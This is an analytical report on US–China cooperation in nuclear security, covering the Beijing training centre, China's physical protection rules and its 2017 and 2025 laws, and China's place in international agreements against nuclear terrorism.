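| CAEA and SNSTC | Construction, most of the fitting-out, staff, operation and maintenance |
| NNSA | Equipment for MPC&A training, instruments for analysing nuclear material, certified reference samples, help with courses |
| US Department of Defense | Equipment for environmental testing, a mock emergency operations centre and response-force training |
| Sandia | Advice on the protection system of a mock processing plant; course design |
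| Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest laboratories | Other equipment and expertise for the design |

Moniz counted five American laboratories, one more than Sandia's list, when he spoke to Dong (2016), in *Nuclear training center on display*.

Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016) called the centre the largest nuclear programme to receive direct funding from both governments, but gave no amounts. The only published figure comes from an unnamed US official, who told The Washington Times in 2013 that Washington would spend $10 million on a building in Beijing. China was responsible for the construction, so the $10 million more likely covers American equipment and advice than the building. It is unclear whether the figure includes the Pentagon's share.

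The United States had paid almost all the costs at Yangshan, but China paid for the Beijing centre's buildings and permanent running costs. This limited the American contribution and made it easier to defend in Washington.

### The Sandia model

Pregenzer wrote in 2011 that the facilities for testing and evaluating security technology would be "based largely on" similar ones at Sandia, a laboratory with decades of experience in protecting nuclear sites. Sandia specialists also advised SNSTC on how to design, operate and test the protection system at the mock processing plant, where trainees practise handling and storing nuclear material securely.

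Sandia's method, like the work before the Beijing Olympics, starts by identifying the attackers a site might face. The main rule is that intruders must need more time to reach their goal than the guards need to stop them. Both times are measured from the alarm, because guards cannot respond to an intruder nobody has noticed.

For example, suppose that an intruder needs one minute to cut through a fence, one to cross the yard, two to break an outer door and four to open a vault, and that guards arrive five minutes after an alarm. The result depends on which sensor detects the intruder first:

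| Where the alarm sounds | Time the intruder still needs | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| At the fence | 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 minutes | 3 minutes before the vault opens |
| At the outer door | 2 + 4 = 6 minutes | 1 minute before the vault opens |
| At the vault | 4 minutes | 1 minute after the vault opens |

These times are invented, but they show why a strong vault door may be useless without a good sensor at the fence. A site can solve the problem in the last row by detecting intruders earlier, adding barriers or moving the guards closer. To choose, its designers need to know how reliably a sensor detects people and how long a barrier delays them. The centre has an outdoor field where specialists can test both.

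### What happens at the centre

The centre stands in a science park in Fangshan District, about 35 km from Tiananmen Square. Its facilities include a dormitory for students and lecturers. They cover 28,000 square metres, according to *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre supports international training efforts*, an IAEA article by Gaspar from early 2020. *SNSTC's Practice in Training and Human Capacity Building*, by SNSTC staff members Chen and Liu, describes most of the equipment.

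The centre's environmental laboratory exposes security equipment to vibration, heat, damp, strong light, salt mist, sand, water and electromagnetic interference, because a sensor that works indoors may fail on a windy coast or raise false alarms in a dust storm. China also wants the centre to certify equipment. Certification could help Chinese manufacturers, whose detectors GAO had treated with some suspicion at Yangshan, but a certificate from a Chinese state body would not necessarily satisfy American auditors.

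Guards in response forces practise on a shooting range up to 50 metres long, where eight people at a time can fire live ammunition or laser guns at projected images. Machines simulate wind, rain, thunder, lightning and snow. In a separate area for tactical training without live ammunition, teams follow a set, timed route through rooms laid out like those of a nuclear facility. They clear each room in turn of mechanical figures, image targets and people playing attackers. Trainees also practise climbing wire fences.

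The analytical laboratory teaches two kinds of measurement for nuclear material accounting. In destructive analysis, a technician takes a small sample and uses it up, for example by dissolving it and sorting its atoms by mass in a spectrometer. This gives very accurate results but takes time. In nondestructive analysis, instruments measure the radiation from a container without opening it, which is quicker but usually less precise. NNSA supplied instruments for both methods and reference samples of known composition for checking the instruments.

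Small errors matter most at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Zhang notes that the uncertainty in a yearly inventory is typically about 1% of the plutonium that passes through. China was preparing to build a plant for 200 tonnes of fuel a year. If plutonium makes up about 1% of that fuel, the uncertainty is:

200,000 kg of fuel × 0.01 × 0.01 = 20 kg of plutonium a year

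An employee who stole a few grams at a time could therefore stay well within the margin of error. Better measurement narrows the margin but does not eliminate it, so such a plant also needs cameras, exit detectors and limits on who can reach the material. The centre teaches physical protection and accounting on the same campus, and its mock plant and bunker let trainees practise them together.

The centre also runs courses on intercepting smuggled material, and customs officials and front-line officers have helped develop its teaching materials. The more specialised customs training takes place at Qinhuangdao, which had held 45 courses for more than 1,280 officials by early 2016. The Beijing centre mainly trains staff of nuclear facilities and law enforcement agencies.

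The centre's courses drew on earlier American teaching. Before it opened, NNSA and CAEA held more than 50 training sessions and technical exchanges, which became the basis for a Chinese curriculum, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement of the opening (2016). SNSTC's experts were also teaching before the new buildings opened. In September 2015, for example, managers and security staff at the Hongyanhe nuclear power plant in north-east China attended a two-day workshop with ten lectures, on subjects from the threat of terrorism to the rules on physical protection.

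### How many people it has trained

Chen and Liu count 26 different courses and 150 training activities and workshops from 2016 to about autumn 2019. More than 3,500 people took part, 30% of them from abroad. Gaspar gives a lower figure, more than 3,000 since the center opened, including 800 foreigners. The figures probably differ because Gaspar refers to people who completed national and regional courses, while Chen and Liu include workshops.

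When the centre opened, CAEA's director, Xu Dazhe, said it could train about 2,000 people a year. Even the higher count averages only about 1,000 a year over the first three and a half years, half of that capacity. The centre may have been busier than this suggests, because a long course with laboratory work takes up more of its time than a two-day workshop. Many accounts of the opening repeated the capacity figure, but it is a poor guide to how many people the centre has taught.

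There appears to be no published independent measure of how much the centre has improved security. The attendance figures come from the organisation that runs the centre or from its partner, the IAEA. Neither Chen and Liu nor Gaspar reports how trainees performed after they returned to work.

A Chinese regulatory official told Zhang in 2012 that guards at enrichment facilities had sometimes switched off the detectors at the exits to make them last longer. Training can teach guards to leave the detectors on, but only an inspection or a realistic test can show whether they do. In one such test, a force-on-force exercise, a team plays the attackers at a working site and tries to defeat its guards. In 2016 Chinese regulations did not require these exercises, so even the authorities lacked one of the best ways to find out whether the training worked.

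### Whether the benefits reached military sites

In 2013, American critics of the centre told The Washington Times that Chinese facilities involved in making nuclear weapons would use the American equipment and training, and that the project would indirectly support the growth of China's arsenal. They saw the Pentagon's involvement as a sign that the assistance was partly military. Caitlin Hayden, a White House spokeswoman, replied that the centre would not be involved in securing Chinese weapons.

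Zhang complained in 2016 that the cooperation did too little for the military sector. The defence laboratories and facilities controlled most of China's weapons-usable material and all of its weapons, but had taken no formal part in the cooperation since the 1990s. In an article for the Huffington Post, Zhang called this "a critical gap" in China's nuclear security.

If the purpose is to stop terrorists, Zhang has the better argument. A sensor on the fence of a military storage site does not make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate, but uranium stolen from that site could threaten any country. Pregenzer also pointed out that the principles of protection are the same for civilian and military material, and that much of the centre's equipment would work for both.

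John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, raised a different objection, that China could afford to solve its own security problems. He thought American help was worth paying for only if it gave the United States some insight into China's bomb material and its control over its weapons. The centre offered little of that. American specialists could see how Chinese civilians trained, but the memorandum did not give them access to the weapons sites. The case for the spending therefore depends on whether Chinese security improved more, or sooner, than it would have without American involvement. That is plausible, given how many of the methods came from Sandia and the other laboratories, but nobody can measure it.

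The training could have reached the military side in several ways. CAEA regulates both the civilian and military sectors. At the time of the opening, its deputy director, Wang Yiren, was also deputy head of the state administration for the defence industry, so the same officials could apply what they learned to both. Zhang reports that people from some of the defence institutions had joined workshops and discussions as individuals. Hecker believes the weapons laboratory CAEP also learned from the civilian CIAE, but is unsure how much.

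This evidence shows that the knowledge could have spread, but not that any military site changed its locks, guards or accounts as a result. The published attendance figures do not help, because they separate Chinese trainees from foreign ones without naming their employers. Hecker's belief is reasonable, since China had good reason to protect its own weapons with methods it already possessed. But it is a judgement by someone who had lost direct contact with the people concerned. It does not contradict Zhang, who was writing about formal participation.

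Pregenzer had also suggested using the centre to test ways of monitoring arms reductions, since Sandia did such tests in very similar facilities. China-US Focus' *Promising China-U.S. Nuclear Partnership Makes Progress* (2016) correctly judged that cooperation was unlikely to extend to the military sector soon, because of distrust and past problems.

### After American officials stepped back

Moniz expected the centre to start a longer partnership. In 2016 he told Dong that the American laboratories would continue to work on training there and on new technology for detection and nuclear forensics (tracing material to its origin). NNSA had promised to help with courses and teaching during the centre's first phase of operation, and both sides planned further work on the curriculum.

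According to NTI, competition between the two governments had "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security by 2026. But the centre stayed open, and Thorpe reports that it still teaches equipment testing, intrusion detection, tactical response and smuggling interdiction to personnel from across the Asia-Pacific. China owned the buildings, employed the instructors and had its own courses, so the centre did not depend on American officials. About three years after it opened, Chen and Liu already mentioned the United States only as a partner in designing and establishing it, and looked mainly to the Chinese government and the IAEA for future support.

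The IAEA has taken over part of the role of foreign partner. In September 2019 it made SNSTC a Collaborating Centre, a status for institutions that help with the agency's research and training. The two agreed to work on improving radiation detectors and physical protection systems, including by testing them in simulated harsh conditions. SNSTC also belongs to the IAEA's network of nuclear security training centres, which held its 2019 annual meeting in Beijing. These international contacts do not depend on relations with Washington. Americans outside government still visit the centre, most recently for an expert dialogue in July 2026.

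The centre's current level of activity is harder to judge because its detailed attendance figures predate the Covid-19 pandemic. In a white paper of November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported more than 6,000 attendances from abroad at Chinese training sessions, but that total covers all peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the white paper has no separate figure for the centre.

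## China's nuclear security reforms and the summits of 2010–2016

World leaders met at the Nuclear Security Summits every two years from 2010 to 2016, and China's best-known promise there was to build the Beijing centre. China also tightened its rules for guarding nuclear material in these years and has since passed two national laws that cover the subject. Several weaknesses that experts identified in 2016 remain.

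### How the summits worked

The leaders of about 50 countries met in Washington in April 2010, in Seoul in March 2012, in The Hague in March 2014 and in Washington again on 31 March and 1 April 2016. Each summit produced a communiqué of shared aims rather than a treaty, and individual governments decided for themselves what practical commitments to make. They reported their progress at the next summit two years later.

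Groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets", that went further than the communiqués. The Nautilus Institute's *Pressing Global Nuclear Security Problems and China's Response* counts more than ten such initiatives after the summit in The Hague. In one, 35 countries promised in 2014 to write IAEA guidance into their national laws and to let foreign experts periodically review their security. China did not sign at first, but announced before the 2016 summit that it would.

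No official body checked the progress reports, and a government that broke a promise risked only embarrassment. Even so, the deadlines seem to have influenced China. The Beijing centre opened and the converted prototype reactor reached full power in the two weeks before the last summit.

That pressure could last only as long as leaders kept meeting. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary of a 2013 seminar in Beijing, an American expert predicted that the summits would not continue in the same form, because the work needed a permanent framework open to more countries. At the final summit, governments adopted action plans for five existing bodies, including the United Nations, the IAEA and Interpol, to continue parts of the work.

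### What Hu and Xi promised

Apart from the centre, Hu Jintao's promises were general. In Seoul he said China would take further steps to secure its own nuclear materials and facilities (Zhang 2012, *Advancing China's Nuclear Security*). Hui Zhang commented that China would first have to find out where its system was vulnerable.

Xi Jinping was more specific in The Hague. He announced that China would invite a team from the IAEA's advisory service on physical protection, in which foreign specialists review a country's rules and visit its sites. China sent the formal invitation in September 2015, and the two sides planned a visit to the Qinshan nuclear power plant for late 2016. Xi also set out four principles, which Zhang treats as a summary of Chinese policy:

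- Countries should develop nuclear energy only if they can keep it secure.
- They should follow common standards, but each may choose the measures that suit its own conditions.
- Security is mainly a national responsibility, but cooperation can strengthen it.
- Governments should deal with the causes of nuclear terrorism as well as the symptoms.

Xi argued for cooperation by comparing the world's nuclear security to a wooden bucket, which holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows. But the principle that each country may choose its own security measures gave China grounds to decline foreign advice.

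China made two more practical commitments in its progress report for the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. It offered to help convert the research reactors it had exported, if the owners agreed, and helped convert Nigeria's in 2018. CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that foreign governments had worried that the terrorist group Boko Haram might reach the Nigerian fuel. China also said it would soon check for radiation in every container entering or leaving Yangshan and a second port, Dongjiang in Tianjin. The original project at Yangshan had covered only exports. China publishes no scanning data that would show whether it kept this promise.

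Chinese statements on nuclear security need careful reading because the usual term, *he anquan*, can mean either nuclear safety or nuclear security. The English version of Xi's summit speech uses the phrase "sensible, coordinated and balanced approach" for nuclear security, while an English translation of China's 2017 law uses it for nuclear safety. The phrase also appears in the State Council Information Office's *中国的核安全* (2019), a white paper on nuclear safety. Some of the achievements that China reported to the summits were therefore mainly about accidents. One was a national exercise in June 2015 with 2,900 participants, which tested the response to a nuclear emergency rather than the guards' ability to stop an attack.

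### The bilateral talks of 2016

In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed to hold annual talks on nuclear security. Officials met for the first round on 20 February 2016, about six weeks before the last summit. The committee that ran the PUNT agreement already approved joint projects, while the new talks let the two governments coordinate on international policy. At the summit, they promised in a joint statement to work together to reduce the threat of nuclear terrorism.

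China and the United States still disagreed on many points. China-US Focus reported that China worried less than the United States about the spread of uranium enrichment technology and supported reprocessing spent fuel, except in Japan. Chinese officials also thought that the United States focused on the symptoms of nuclear terrorism and ignored its causes, which some Chinese took to include American threats and an unfair international order. Despite these differences, the two countries did practical work together on ports, reactors and training.

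### Rules for guarding and accounting

Chinese nuclear requirements have four levels. The legislature passes laws, the State Council (China's cabinet) issues regulations, ministries write more detailed rules, and regulators publish guidelines. The guidelines are not legally binding, but operators are expected to treat them as compulsory.

In 2016, China's main binding requirements for protecting nuclear material were a 1987 regulation and its 1990 implementing rules, neither of which mentioned nuclear terrorism. The most important update was made in 2008 through guidelines, the lowest level of regulation, issued by China's National Nuclear Safety Administration (unrelated to the American NNSA).

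The 1990 rules divide material into three categories according to how useful it would be to a bomb-maker:

| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 10 g, less than 2 kg | 10 g or less |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 10 g, up to 1 kg |
| Barriers | Two complete barriers | Two barriers, at least one complete | One complete barrier |
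| Storage | Vault or special container | Strong room or solid container | Security container |
| Guards | Armed, 24 hours a day | Armed guards or assigned staff, day and night | Assigned staff |

A Category I vault also needs two locks and two people to open it, so that no employee can enter alone. The original core of an MNSR, with 998 g of uranium-235, falls 2 g short of Category II. A site holding one such core could therefore protect weapons-grade uranium with a single barrier and no armed guard, which makes sense because one core contains far too little uranium for a bomb.

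Chinese regulators told Zhang that China spent hundreds of millions of dollars on improving nuclear security between 2010 and 2016. Nuclear power plants installed radiation and metal detectors, full-height turnstiles and biometric checks at their entrances. CAEA also began inspecting sites without warning. In July 2014 it inspected Daya Bay, one of eight nuclear power plants chosen for these checks, but did not publish the results.

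SNSTC, which runs the Beijing centre, also made CAEA a more independent regulator. Before 2011, CAEA relied mainly on CIAE for technical advice, even though it regulated CIAE.

### The attackers a site must be able to resist

Under the 2008 guidelines, every civilian nuclear site was to plan around a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers it must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and any help from employees. Designers of earlier Chinese facilities had mainly considered natural disasters and accidents.

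China did not set a national standard for how strong these attackers should be. Each operator wrote its own description, taking account of local social and economic conditions, and the regulator reviewed it. Local knowledge is useful, but an operator that pays for its own defences has a reason to plan for a weak attacker. Li Ganjie, then head of the safety regulator, acknowledged in 2008 that existing power plants might be unable to resist a large, well-organised group with powerful weapons.

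Zhang proposed a minimum standard for all civilian and military sites. Each would have to withstand a well-placed insider, a modest group of trained and well-armed outsiders who could split into more than one team, and the insider and outsiders working together.

The guidelines also called for operators to look for weaknesses and test individual parts of their security systems. But a fence, an alarm and a guard force may each pass a test and still fail together, which is why the IAEA recommends mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. SNSTC planned to hold these at training sites, which would give the guards practice but wouldn't show how well the security at a working plant would hold up. China may also have lacked the experience to run such an exercise safely at an operating reactor. Zhang replied that the United States had shown this was possible, and suggested that Chinese experts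 learn from American exercises.

### The laws of 2017 and 2025

China has since given nuclear security a firmer legal basis. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in force since January 2018, is mostly about preventing accidents. But it also requires operators to protect facilities and material from theft and sabotage, account for their nuclear material, and match their physical protection to the material they hold.

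The broader Atomic Energy Law took much longer. The legislature that took office in 1993 already had it in its plans (NPC Observer, *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2025). In 2016 Hui Zhang expected it to pass that year, but the Standing Committee did not begin the law's first reading until April 2024. While the draft was before the legislature, the IAEA sent a legal mission to China at CAEA's request and held its first national training course on nuclear law there (IAEA, 2025).

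The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the law on 12 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 January 2026. The Chinese text, *中华人民共和国原子能法* (2025), uses the more exact term *he anbao* for nuclear security. The law requires anyone who holds nuclear or other radioactive material to guard against theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and nuclear terrorism. It also provides for a national system of material control and accounting, and requires a licence to hold, use, produce, store, transport or dispose of nuclear material.

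If an operator neglects security, the authorities must first order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or fails, they can fine it between 1 million and 5 million yuan (roughly $140,000 to $700,000) and suspend or revoke its licence. They can also fine the managers responsible. Even the largest fine would hardly matter to a company running a power reactor, so losing the licence is the more serious threat.

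At the third reading, legislators added a duty to prevent cyberattacks. China Daily's *Draft law highlights cybersecurity in operation of nuclear facilities* (2025) reported that the draft at that stage also contained a clause allowing China to retaliate against countries that impose discriminatory restrictions on its nuclear sector. The final law contains both provisions and a general promise to encourage international cooperation. It therefore leaves room for further joint work but also provides for a worse relationship with other nuclear powers.

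The law leaves the rules for protecting military nuclear activities to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. They are to base those rules on the law's principles. The law's detailed requirements therefore do not cover the sites that hold most of China's weapons-usable material, which were also outside the official cooperation with the United States.

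A separate set of Nuclear Security Regulations could specify much of what the law leaves open, such as the threat each site must resist. CAEA led the drafting and sent a version to the State Council in 2015. Hui Zhang thought the State Council might approve it in 2017, but it is unclear whether it did.

### Insiders and complacency

Employees are the hardest thieves to stop because they have permission to enter and may know the weak points. Zhang writes that nearly all the stolen HEU and plutonium seized by authorities worldwide was in bulk form, such as powder, and that insiders had apparently taken it from processing plants unnoticed.

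In December 2010, China tested a pilot reprocessing plant in Gansu province with real spent fuel and stopped after ten days. One problem was a very high percentage of "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded and measured amounts. Such a gap usually comes from measurement errors or material left in pipes, but it could also hide a theft. The plant shared some facilities with an older military plant that lacked modern accounting.

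Corruption is another reason to worry about insiders. A former head of China National Nuclear Corporation, the main state nuclear company, went to prison in 2010 for bribery and abuse of power, and prosecutors pursued several other senior nuclear officials. These cases are only indirect evidence, because none involved nuclear material and an executive who takes bribes over contracts poses a very different risk from a technician with vault access. Still, they support Hui Zhang's advice that every operator should screen its staff for reliability.

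Security also depends on whether employees take the threat seriously. Some senior Chinese managers believed that 50 years without an accident proved the system worked, although a good accident record is weak evidence of resistance to theft. Staff sometimes played down faults to avoid punishment, and many were used to obeying their bosses even when the bosses broke the rules. Former military plants had a tradition of secrecy that made operators reluctant to discuss problems with inspectors. Complacency was also a problem in the United States, where protesters broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in July 2012.

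The government responded with lectures, training and a joint policy statement by three agencies in 2014. But when Zhang returned to the subject in *China's Nuclear Spent Fuel Management and Nuclear Security Issues* (2017), insider threats, security culture and cyber security were still on the list of things to improve. The 2025 law has dealt with only some of the problems:

| Weakness in 2016 | What has changed |
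|---|---|
| Main binding rules date from before 2001 | Two laws now cover nuclear terrorism, but the fate of the detailed regulations is unclear |
| No national standard for the attackers a site must resist | The 2025 law does not set one |
| No required force-on-force exercises | The 2025 law does not require them |
| No specific nuclear rules on cyberattacks | The 2025 law requires operators to prevent them and respond to them |
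| Risk of insider theft | The law requires accounting and licences, but not staff screening |
| Complacency and secrecy | More training, but no published evidence of its effect |

China may have detailed, unpublished rules that cover some of the remaining gaps. Foreign experts would have no way to know this, which would make it harder for China to reassure other countries.

### How Chinese specialists came to see the threat

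The specialists who told Hecker in 2004 that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China gradually changed their minds, partly because the 2008 Olympics were approaching. At the workshops, the Americans described their experience of the September 2001 attacks and their joint work with Russia and Kazakhstan on nuclear material that the Soviet Union had left at its Semipalatinsk test site. The danger there was easier to picture because the material was real and poorly guarded.

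Hecker's colleagues probably took the threat of a terrorist nuclear bomb more seriously than most of their profession did. In interviews between 2011 and 2013, Zhang found that many Chinese experts still thought terrorists had very little chance of stealing bomb material in China and turning it into a weapon. They considered a dirty bomb more likely, as does the US National Academies.

The two sides differed more on how to treat a very unlikely disaster. In June 2014, about 25 American and Chinese experts and officials met in Washington for a dialogue funded by NNSA. *Strengthening US-China Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific* (Santoro and Cossa 2014) reports that the Chinese tended to ask how likely a nuclear crisis was, while the Americans gave its consequences as much weight as its likelihood. In the American view, even a small chance of losing a city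 justifies a large effort. The Americans remained more worried than the Chinese about nuclear terrorism, but the gap had narrowed, and China had given nuclear security much more attention since the Olympics.

### Testing the explanations for China's reforms

In 2016, Hui Zhang listed reasons for China's reforms, including the summits, the growth of nuclear power, domestic terrorism, cooperation with the United States, the country's image, treaty obligations and advice from the IAEA. All probably played some part, but the timing of the reforms helps show which mattered most.

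The 2008 Olympics plausibly explain the early changes. China secured radioactive sources before the Games and issued its new protection guidelines the same year. But a single event cannot explain the spending and legislation of the next 17 years.

Domestic terrorism came too late to explain the start of the reforms. Zhang counts more than forty attacks between 2013 and early 2016 that killed several hundred people, and attributes them to the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur separatist group. They included a car attack in Tiananmen Square and a mass stabbing at Kunming railway station. By then China had issued the guidelines and promised the Beijing centre. The attacks may have added urgency to the inspections of 2014 and the Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015, but that law was not specifically about nuclear terrorism. None of the attacks Zhang describes was on a heavily guarded site.

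China's reactor programme better explains why the effort continued. In February 2016 China had 30 power reactors operating and 24 under construction, and by 2025 nearly half of the reactors being built worldwide were in China. An attack on a nuclear site, even in another country, could turn the public and investors against nuclear power, so China still had a reason to improve security after the summits ended. However, the same concern applies at least as much to accidents as to terrorism, which helps explain why only a few of the Atomic Energy Law's 62 articles deal with security.

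There is strong evidence that reputation mattered too. Chinese experts told Zhang that the need to keep international promises was a major reason for the reforms, and China finished two of its main summit projects just in time for the last meeting. *关于《中华人民共和国原子能法（草案）》的说明* (Zhang Kejian, 2025), the official explanation of the Atomic Energy Law, gave protecting China's image as a responsible nuclear power as one reason for passing the law. Zhang Kejian, who headed CAEA, was presenting the draft to legislators in Beijing, so the argument was not meant only for foreign audiences.

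But China was mostly unwilling to give up secrecy to improve its image. In 2016 the American non-profit NTI ranked it 19th, just below Russia, in its index of how well countries protect nuclear material from theft. China scored relatively poorly in NTI's reports largely because it published so little. It could have raised its scores by releasing inspection results or more of its rules, but it mostly chose not to.

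Cooperation also helped relations with Washington, where preventing nuclear terrorism was a high priority, and gave China access to American methods. Zhang's *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* describes how Chinese specialists visited American facilities and attended workshops on insider threats and the design of protection systems. These methods probably influenced how China carried out its reforms more than its decision to make them. Analysts at IAPCM, the warhead design institute in Beijing, were especially keen to learn how to assess terrorist threats and trace nuclear material to its source. Hecker and specialists from Sandia worked with them on threat analysis for nearly ten years, until the Covid-19 pandemic.

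## China in the multilateral agreements against nuclear terrorism

China joined most of the international agreements against nuclear terrorism. It was a founding partner in the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia led, and it has duties under two conventions and a Security Council resolution. It did not join the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for intercepting suspicious cargo.

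### The Global Initiative

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin announced the Global Initiative in St Petersburg on 15 July 2006. A government could become a partner by endorsing eight non-binding principles in a letter, if the co-chairs, the United States and Russia, agreed. The principles, as set out in NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, cover guarding and accounting for material, securing civilian sites, detecting and seizing smuggled material, denying terrorists money and shelter, criminal law, responding to attacks, and sharing information.

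Thirteen countries, including China, attended the first meeting of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in Rabat in October 2006, and the Initiative had 86 partners ten years later. The low threshold for participation was part of its appeal, because many governments dislike admitting that they could not cope with a nuclear or radiological attack. *Ten Years of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* (Erästö and Herbach, 2016) describes how the Initiative worked without a fixed bureaucracy. The co-chairs ran it with help from a coordinating group, which Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands led in turn. Working groups dealt with detection, nuclear forensics and emergency response.

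By April 2016 the partners had held 85 events in 30 countries, including 22 exercises. Some were table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis. One in the Netherlands was a mock trial to practise using nuclear forensics as evidence. Others took place in the field, including one in June 2008 in which Kazakhstan and eight other countries rehearsed their response to terrorists seizing a nuclear site near Almaty.

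The Almaty exercise was unusual because it concerned the security of a nuclear facility, while the three working groups dealt mainly with what to do after material had gone missing. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told Erästö and Herbach that the Initiative had never focused much on preventing theft, probably because its members assumed that other bodies were doing so. Several officials involved preferred to leave prevention to the IAEA. The Initiative also excluded the military material of countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as China and the United States. It therefore supplemented the two countries' work on guards, accounting and reactor fuel but could not have replaced it.

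Erästö and Herbach found its effect hard to measure. Nobody monitored whether partners improved their security, and nearly all the countries that hosted events had also attended the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit, so they were probably already interested in nuclear security.

### China's part in it

In December 2007 China hosted a workshop in Beijing on responding to radiation emergencies. According to NNSA's *U.S. and China Cooperate on Nuclear Emergency Response* (2007), the agency and CAEA, its usual Chinese counterpart, organised briefings for 55 representatives of 15 countries, who also practised searching for radioactive material in field exercises. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department and a senior US energy official opened the workshop.

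This is the only event in China on Erästö and Herbach's list, which runs to June 2016 and includes nine in Morocco. NTI's chronology of the following three years lists meetings in India, Japan, Argentina and other countries, but none in China. China was also not among the nine governments that wrote the Initiative's progress statement for the 2016 summit. Hosting is an imperfect measure of involvement, and the attendance records are too incomplete to tell how often Chinese experts went to events abroad, but China clearly did not help to lead the Initiative.

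In April 2016 China-US Focus argued that nuclear terrorism was a new enough subject for China to help write the rules, as a "regime-maker rather than a regime-taker". It suggested that China could take a leading role in the Global Initiative, which the quarrel between Washington and Moscow had weakened. China did not do so, likely in part because it already had direct access to American expertise and was about to offer regional training at its own centre in Beijing.

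### The pause of 2022

The Global Initiative at first seemed to withstand the decline in American–Russian relations. Two years after Russia annexed Crimea, Erästö and Herbach called it a particularly stable platform for cooperation between the two countries. In June 2019, Putin sent the partners a message about continuing to work together despite a difficult global situation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT* (2019).

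After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the co-chairs agreed to pause all official activities. According to the Initiative's website, there would be no meetings "until further notice". Dozens of countries, including China, lost a forum because of a dispute between its two co-chairs. The partners could in theory have elected other co-chairs, since they voted on the posts every four years, but the Initiative had no permanent staff to continue the work in the meantime.

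The United States and Romania launched a replacement, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, in Bucharest in November 2024. Laili (2025), in *Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism (Global FTPRNT)*, counts more than 200 participants from 63 countries. The founding statement, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), describes the forum as a gathering of "likeminded partners". Twenty-seven other governments, most of them American allies, endorsed the statement, but China did not. China may still have attended without endorsing it, as Malaysia did, but the new forum is much less suited than the old one to bringing rivals together.

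### The two conventions

The binding agreements have lasted better. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) lists both conventions and the Amendment to the older one among the treaties China has joined.

| Agreement | Main duties | China joined | United States joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (in force 1987) | Protect civilian material during international transport; make theft a crime; help recover stolen material | January 1989 | December 1982 |
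| Amendment to that convention (in force 2016) | Protect civilian material and facilities at home against theft and sabotage | September 2009 | July 2015 |
| International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (in force 2007) | Punish nuclear terrorism; prosecute or extradite suspects; share information about planned attacks | November 2010 | September 2015 |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials from non-state actors through laws, security and border controls | Binding on all UN members from April 2004 | Same |

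The original physical protection convention mostly covers shipments. It requires stricter security for more dangerous material. For the most sensitive category, a country must use guards in close contact with a response force and give access only to people it has found trustworthy. A country must also tell other affected countries about a theft as soon as possible.

The Amendment, adopted in 2005, extended these duties to material in domestic use and to nuclear facilities. Each country must have a law on physical protection, an authority to enforce it, and security arrangements that follow 12 principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". One principle is that the regulator should be effectively independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. This is awkward for China because CAEA is the regulator and also promotes nuclear energy.

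The Amendment does not apply to material kept for military purposes. Its preamble states only the governments' understanding that such material receives, and will continue to receive, "stringent physical protection". The treaty therefore leaves out China's military stocks, as does the official cooperation between China and the United States.

The nuclear terrorism convention covers anyone who unlawfully possesses radioactive material or a nuclear device and intends to kill, seriously injure, or cause substantial damage. It also covers credible threats. A country that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the person or send the case to its own prosecutors. It cannot refuse extradition merely because the crime was political, but it can refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is a cover for persecution.

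As NTI points out, the convention does not define terrorism. It defines each offence by what a person does and intends, so countries did not have to agree on which groups are terrorists. China blames the East Turkestan Islamic Movement for attacks at home, while the United States removed the group from one of its terrorism lists in 2020. Both governments can still agree that someone who steals caesium to make a dirty bomb has committed a crime.

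Both conventions let one country take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice over a dispute about the treaty, but a country can opt out of that procedure when it joins. China did so through a reservation to each convention, so no government can use either treaty to take China to court for guarding its material badly. The United States also opted out of the court procedure in the nuclear terrorism convention when it ratified the treaty on 30 September 2015 (United Nations, *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*).

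China accepted the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material almost six years before the United States did, and the nuclear terrorism convention almost five years before. The United States had championed both, but Congress did not pass the criminal laws needed to join them until 2015. China therefore had the better record on these treaties for most of the period when American specialists were advising it on nuclear security.

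### Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. It requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials for making them through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licensing. Unlike the physical protection convention, the resolution makes no exception for military material. But it requires only "appropriate effective" measures, and each government decides what those are. A committee of the Council collects national reports but cannot inspect anything.

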